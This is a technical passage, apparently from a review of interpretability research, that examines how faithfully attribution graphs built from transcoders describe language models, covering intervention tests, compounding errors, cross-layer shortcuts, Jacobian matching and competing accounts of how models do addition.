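For 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A feature's total influence on the output, which counts paths of every length, predicted the change best. Its direct edge to the output was a worse predictor, and its activity was worse still. Predictions that ignored the longer paths in a graph were less accurate, so those paths carry some true information about the original model.

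They also measured how switching off a feature affected later features. For each pair, they compared the graph's value for the earlier feature's influence on the later one with the proportional change in the later feature's activity. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they match exactly, averaged 0.72. In their example plots, few pairs had a large influence in the graph but no measured effect, or a large effect but little influence.

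A correlation of 0.72 is good for an automatic method, but it means that the graph's ranking accounts for only about half of the variation in the experimental ranking (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Rankings also ignore the size of effects, so a graph that overstated every effect tenfold would get the same score. Influence has no sign, so the test uses the absolute value of each change and doesn't show whether features rose or fell as predicted.

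### Errors that grow from layer to layer

A stricter test compares the whole internal state of the local replacement model with that of the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, holding attention patterns fixed, and compared the effects layer by layer. Some changes added a random direction to the residual stream, and others added a direction that a particular feature responds to. The changes they considered most realistic altered the activity of an earlier feature.

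One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated. The normalised squared error is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a prediction of no change. Two changes with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even after the best rescaling. Most of the error therefore seems to come from the direction of the change, not its size.

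The discrepancies compounded over the following layers, because each layer works on the output of the one before. The direction of a change became gradually less accurate, but its size could be far off. If each layer made a change 20% too large, it would be about six times too large after ten layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed scaling factors are responsible. The original model rescales its activity at every layer, which limits how much a disturbance can grow, while the local replacement model keeps using the factors from the undisturbed run.

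The largest dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones on direction and clearly worse on size, although they reconstruct the MLP layers' outputs better. Evidently, imitating a layer's outputs on ordinary text is a different task from imitating how the layer responds to a change. Olah's toy transcoder suggests one way a transcoder could do the first well and the second badly. Its feature for a repeated list gave the right output for that list but the wrong output when the list changed slightly. A larger dictionary has more room for such narrow features, though nobody has shown that they caused the worse results.

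Per-layer transcoders got the direction right about as often as cross-layer ones. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a related pattern in an image classifier. Replacing only the late layers with transcoders of either type kept performance close to the original, but replacing all the layers for every part of the image lowered it.

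These results seem to conflict with the case studies, in which interventions mostly worked. This is partly because the case studies don't require an exact match and usually report the choice of layers that gave the largest effect. The intervention also runs through the original model's layers, so errors in the replacement model affect the prediction but not the experiment. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate "at a very coarse level", with predictions that are fairly good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers after it.

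### Confirmations that are nearly guaranteed

Some agreement between a graph and an intervention follows from how researchers carry out the intervention. If they added a cross-layer feature's contribution at each layer as the model ran, they could count part of its effect twice, because the contribution at layer 2 may already cause part of the one at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance what the MLP layers in that range would output if the feature's activity were different, and hold the outputs at those values. The model runs normally only after that range.

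Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C promotes the word "Austin". Researchers suppress A across a range of layers that ends where B reads its input. With attention patterns fixed, A affects B through the same fixed weights used to calculate the edge between them in the graph. B is therefore certain to fall by the predicted amount, whatever the original model normally does with it. The informative results are the effects on C and on the probability of "Austin".

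The choice of range determines which knock-on effects the experiment can test. If the range extends past the layers where B writes its output, the held values overwrite B's effect on C, and C may not respond even if the graph is right. The researchers could instead recalculate every feature within the range, but this "iterative patching" passes the activity through the transcoder repeatedly, so the transcoder's errors build up.

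These guaranteed effects probably contribute to the correlation of 0.72. In that test, the range ended two layers after the layer where the suppressed feature reads its input, so some of the affected features were inside the range. Separating the results by the distance between features would show how much of the correlation comes from knock-on effects.

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons why an experiment can contradict the graph after the end of the range. The direct effect may be real, but mechanisms that the graph missed may overwhelm it. Or the graph may show an indirect effect, through one or more intermediate features, that doesn't exist in the original model. Only the second is a failure of mechanistic faithfulness, and a failed intervention doesn't by itself show which has happened.

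### Why researchers push features below zero

Setting a feature to zero often changes the output very little. To get a clear effect, Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original activity. When introducing features from another prompt, they often had to make those features much more active than normal. The researchers suspect that even when a feature plays the role the graph suggests, the intervention captures only part of the mechanism.

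Suppose a later feature receives +10 from everything in the model that represents Texas. The Texas supernode supplies 6, and the other 4 come from error nodes and features that the researchers left out of it. Setting the supernode to zero leaves +4, which may be enough for the model to still answer "Austin". Setting it to the opposite of its normal activity gives −6 + 4 = −2, and the answer changes. The need for such a strong intervention would then be a sign of how much of the model's representation of Texas the supernode leaves out.

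A strong push also makes the result harder to interpret. A feature's activity is never negative in normal operation, so pushing it below zero shows how the model responds to a state it never reaches by itself. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. An attribution is faithful if it predicts the effects of a specified set of interventions to within a stated tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for those interventions. Changes to a concept must therefore stay within the range of activity that researchers have observed, and many of the interventions in the case studies would not.

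The results of an intervention also depend on other choices in its design. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* lists six ways in which experiments that remove parts of a model differ, and shows on three circuits from earlier research that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to such details. Those circuits were not built from attribution graphs, but any test that removes features could have the same problem.

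Lindsey and colleagues respond that the effects on a model's output are the most important evidence, because an output is easy to interpret and constrained patching doesn't guarantee the result. This argument is persuasive when the output changes in a specific way that the graph predicted, as when Haiku answered "Sacramento" after the swap from Texas to California. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce the capital of the right state. But several different routes from "California" to "Sacramento" would give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model took.

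Connections between features help slightly in predicting which features will affect the output. In a May 2026 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers observed that two features can both be active on a prompt while only one affects the answer, because they connect to different later features. They ranked each feature's connections by strength and by how often the connected features were active together. Showing these connections to a language model modestly improved how well it picked out the feature that would change the output.

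### Graphs that skip a step

A graph can have few error nodes and still leave out a step that the original model takes. The Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another only in the per-layer graph may be an example, but nobody knows which graph is closer to what 18L does. Lange and colleagues hand-built the toy model in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* so that they would know which steps it takes.

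The model takes four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each either +1 or −1. It outputs "true" if *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. Four neurons in the first layer detect the differences, and one neuron in the second layer checks whether both pairs contain a difference. Removing the second-layer neuron makes the task impossible, so the model needs both steps.

Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer. Four each recognised one of the four combinations that make the answer true, and the other four each detected that the two values in one of the pairs were the same. A per-layer transcoder, which can't write to later layers, learned the correct two steps.

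The penalty that keeps the number of active features low encourages this shortcut. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, which grows more slowly than the number of layers the feature writes to. A feature that writes with a strength of 1 to each of nine layers has a combined length of √9 = 3, while nine separate features that each write to one layer have a total length of 9. The penalty also levels off for very active features, so writing to another layer can add almost nothing to it. Training therefore favours one early feature that writes to many layers over a series of features that take one step each.

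#### Evidence from real models

In GPT-2, Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Their per-layer transcoders, trained the same way, had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the direct contributions to the output in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs they came about equally from every layer. The theory predicts these results, but a transcoder that correctly merged repeated copies of a feature would also move activity to early layers.

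The researchers also compared the two kinds of graph on the MIT licence, a software licence that Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer graph contains features for lists of present-tense verbs, which combine with features for forms of "sell". The cross-layer graph has no equivalent of the verb-list features, and suggests that the model looks up the memorised word directly.

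The verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them made Gemma write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. Since Gemma can't have memorised the invented one, the features seem to belong to a general mechanism that the cross-layer graph leaves out. Lange and colleagues caution that Gemma may use a lookup table for the MIT licence, in which case the per-layer graph would be the misleading one.

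#### Objections and proposed fixes

One commenter on the LessWrong version of the study argued that the licence example only shows that this transcoder missed a feature. The researchers replied that this was their point, because the training objective makes such omissions likely. Another commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers liked the test but did not accept it as a definition of faithfulness, since two multiplication procedures can give the same answer for every pair of numbers through different steps.

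How much this disagreement matters depends on how people use the graphs. A skipped step that never changes the model's answers is tolerable when the goal is to predict those answers, but not when it is to learn whether the model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it, because that step distinguishes the two.

Lange and colleagues' preferred fix is to penalise what a feature writes to each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to nine layers would be about nine times that for writing to one. They had not tested it, but a commenter who had tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, such as five. Training would also take less compute, but a feature could still skip steps within its range.

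### Comparing responses to small changes

Olah proposed training transcoders to respond to small changes as the layers they replace do. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the absolute-value example, the original model's Jacobian for the repeated list is nonzero only on the diagonal, because each output depends on only one input. The transcoder's memorising feature makes the entries linking all three active inputs to all three active outputs nonzero. When Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, the memorising feature disappeared, though some of the remaining features were slightly inaccurate.

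The full table would take too much computation for a large model, but training can compare how the two respond to small random changes, which gives the same penalty on average. Olah warns against aiming for an exact match. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other things, its Jacobian will contain traces of those other things, and a transcoder that copied them would be harder to interpret.

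*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October 2026, measured this kind of match in existing per-layer transcoders. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's was about 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match. Almost all of the similarity came from features that closely resemble a single neuron in the original model. These scored about 0.3 on their own, and the other features scored about 0.05.

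Features that don't resemble a neuron were also less stable. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and looked for features that appeared in both. When each transcoder had about a million features, only 22,000 matched, and nearly half of those resembled a neuron. Retraining the transcoder could therefore give a graph quite different nodes, even if the original model had not changed.

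The other features still have some use. In a test on 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Transcoders can evidently pick out concepts that no single neuron represents, but it is less clear whether the model uses those concepts. The Jacobian comparison also covers only very small changes, and the researchers did not test whether it predicts the effects of interventions.

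They also took a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest, because a feature that correctly combined the work of neurons in several layers would not resemble any one of them either.

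### Lookup tables or a helix

Features can also split up a structure that the original model represents as a whole. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a kind of helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. On a circle with a period of 10, adding 1 turns the position by 36 degrees, so numbers with the same last digit are at the same point.

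According to their account, the models add numbers by adding angles, much as a clock hand moves forward by a number of hours. On a circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so for 36 + 59 the last digits, 6 and 9, are at 216 and 324 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5. Other circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 100, give more information about the sum.

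Attribution graphs for addition show lookup features but no helix. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not the relationships between representations. For example, placing the digits in order on a circle shows that 6 is closer to 7 than to 2, but a list of features for final digits does not.

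Ameisen and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. They think their features for last digits and approximate sizes resemble high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. They also found features that circles can't describe, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, which suggests that the helix account is incomplete. But they accept that some of their less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be by-products of a circular representation.

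If each lookup feature stands for one stretch of a circle, the graph could describe the model's computation correctly but in a needlessly complicated way. Olah treats this as a failure of simplicity, which makes a model harder to understand. He considers unfaithfulness more serious because it makes the explanation false. The dispute over addition could be about simplicity or faithfulness. The two accounts also come from different models, so Haiku may not add the way the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied do.

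Later work on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that transcoders don't always lose the periodic structure. Feucht and colleagues (2026) traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer, whose activity repeats at regular intervals as the numbers increase. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found features resembling these neurons in three published transcoders. Removing the features' contributions reduced the model's addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. A reader could easily label one such feature in a graph as an entry in a lookup table, and would see the repeating pattern only by plotting the feature's activity over many sums.

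Swapping one whole number for another in the model can't easily settle the question, because both accounts predict the correct sum for the new number. A better test would move a number's representation gradually around the circle and check whether the answer changes smoothly or jumps from one entry to the next.
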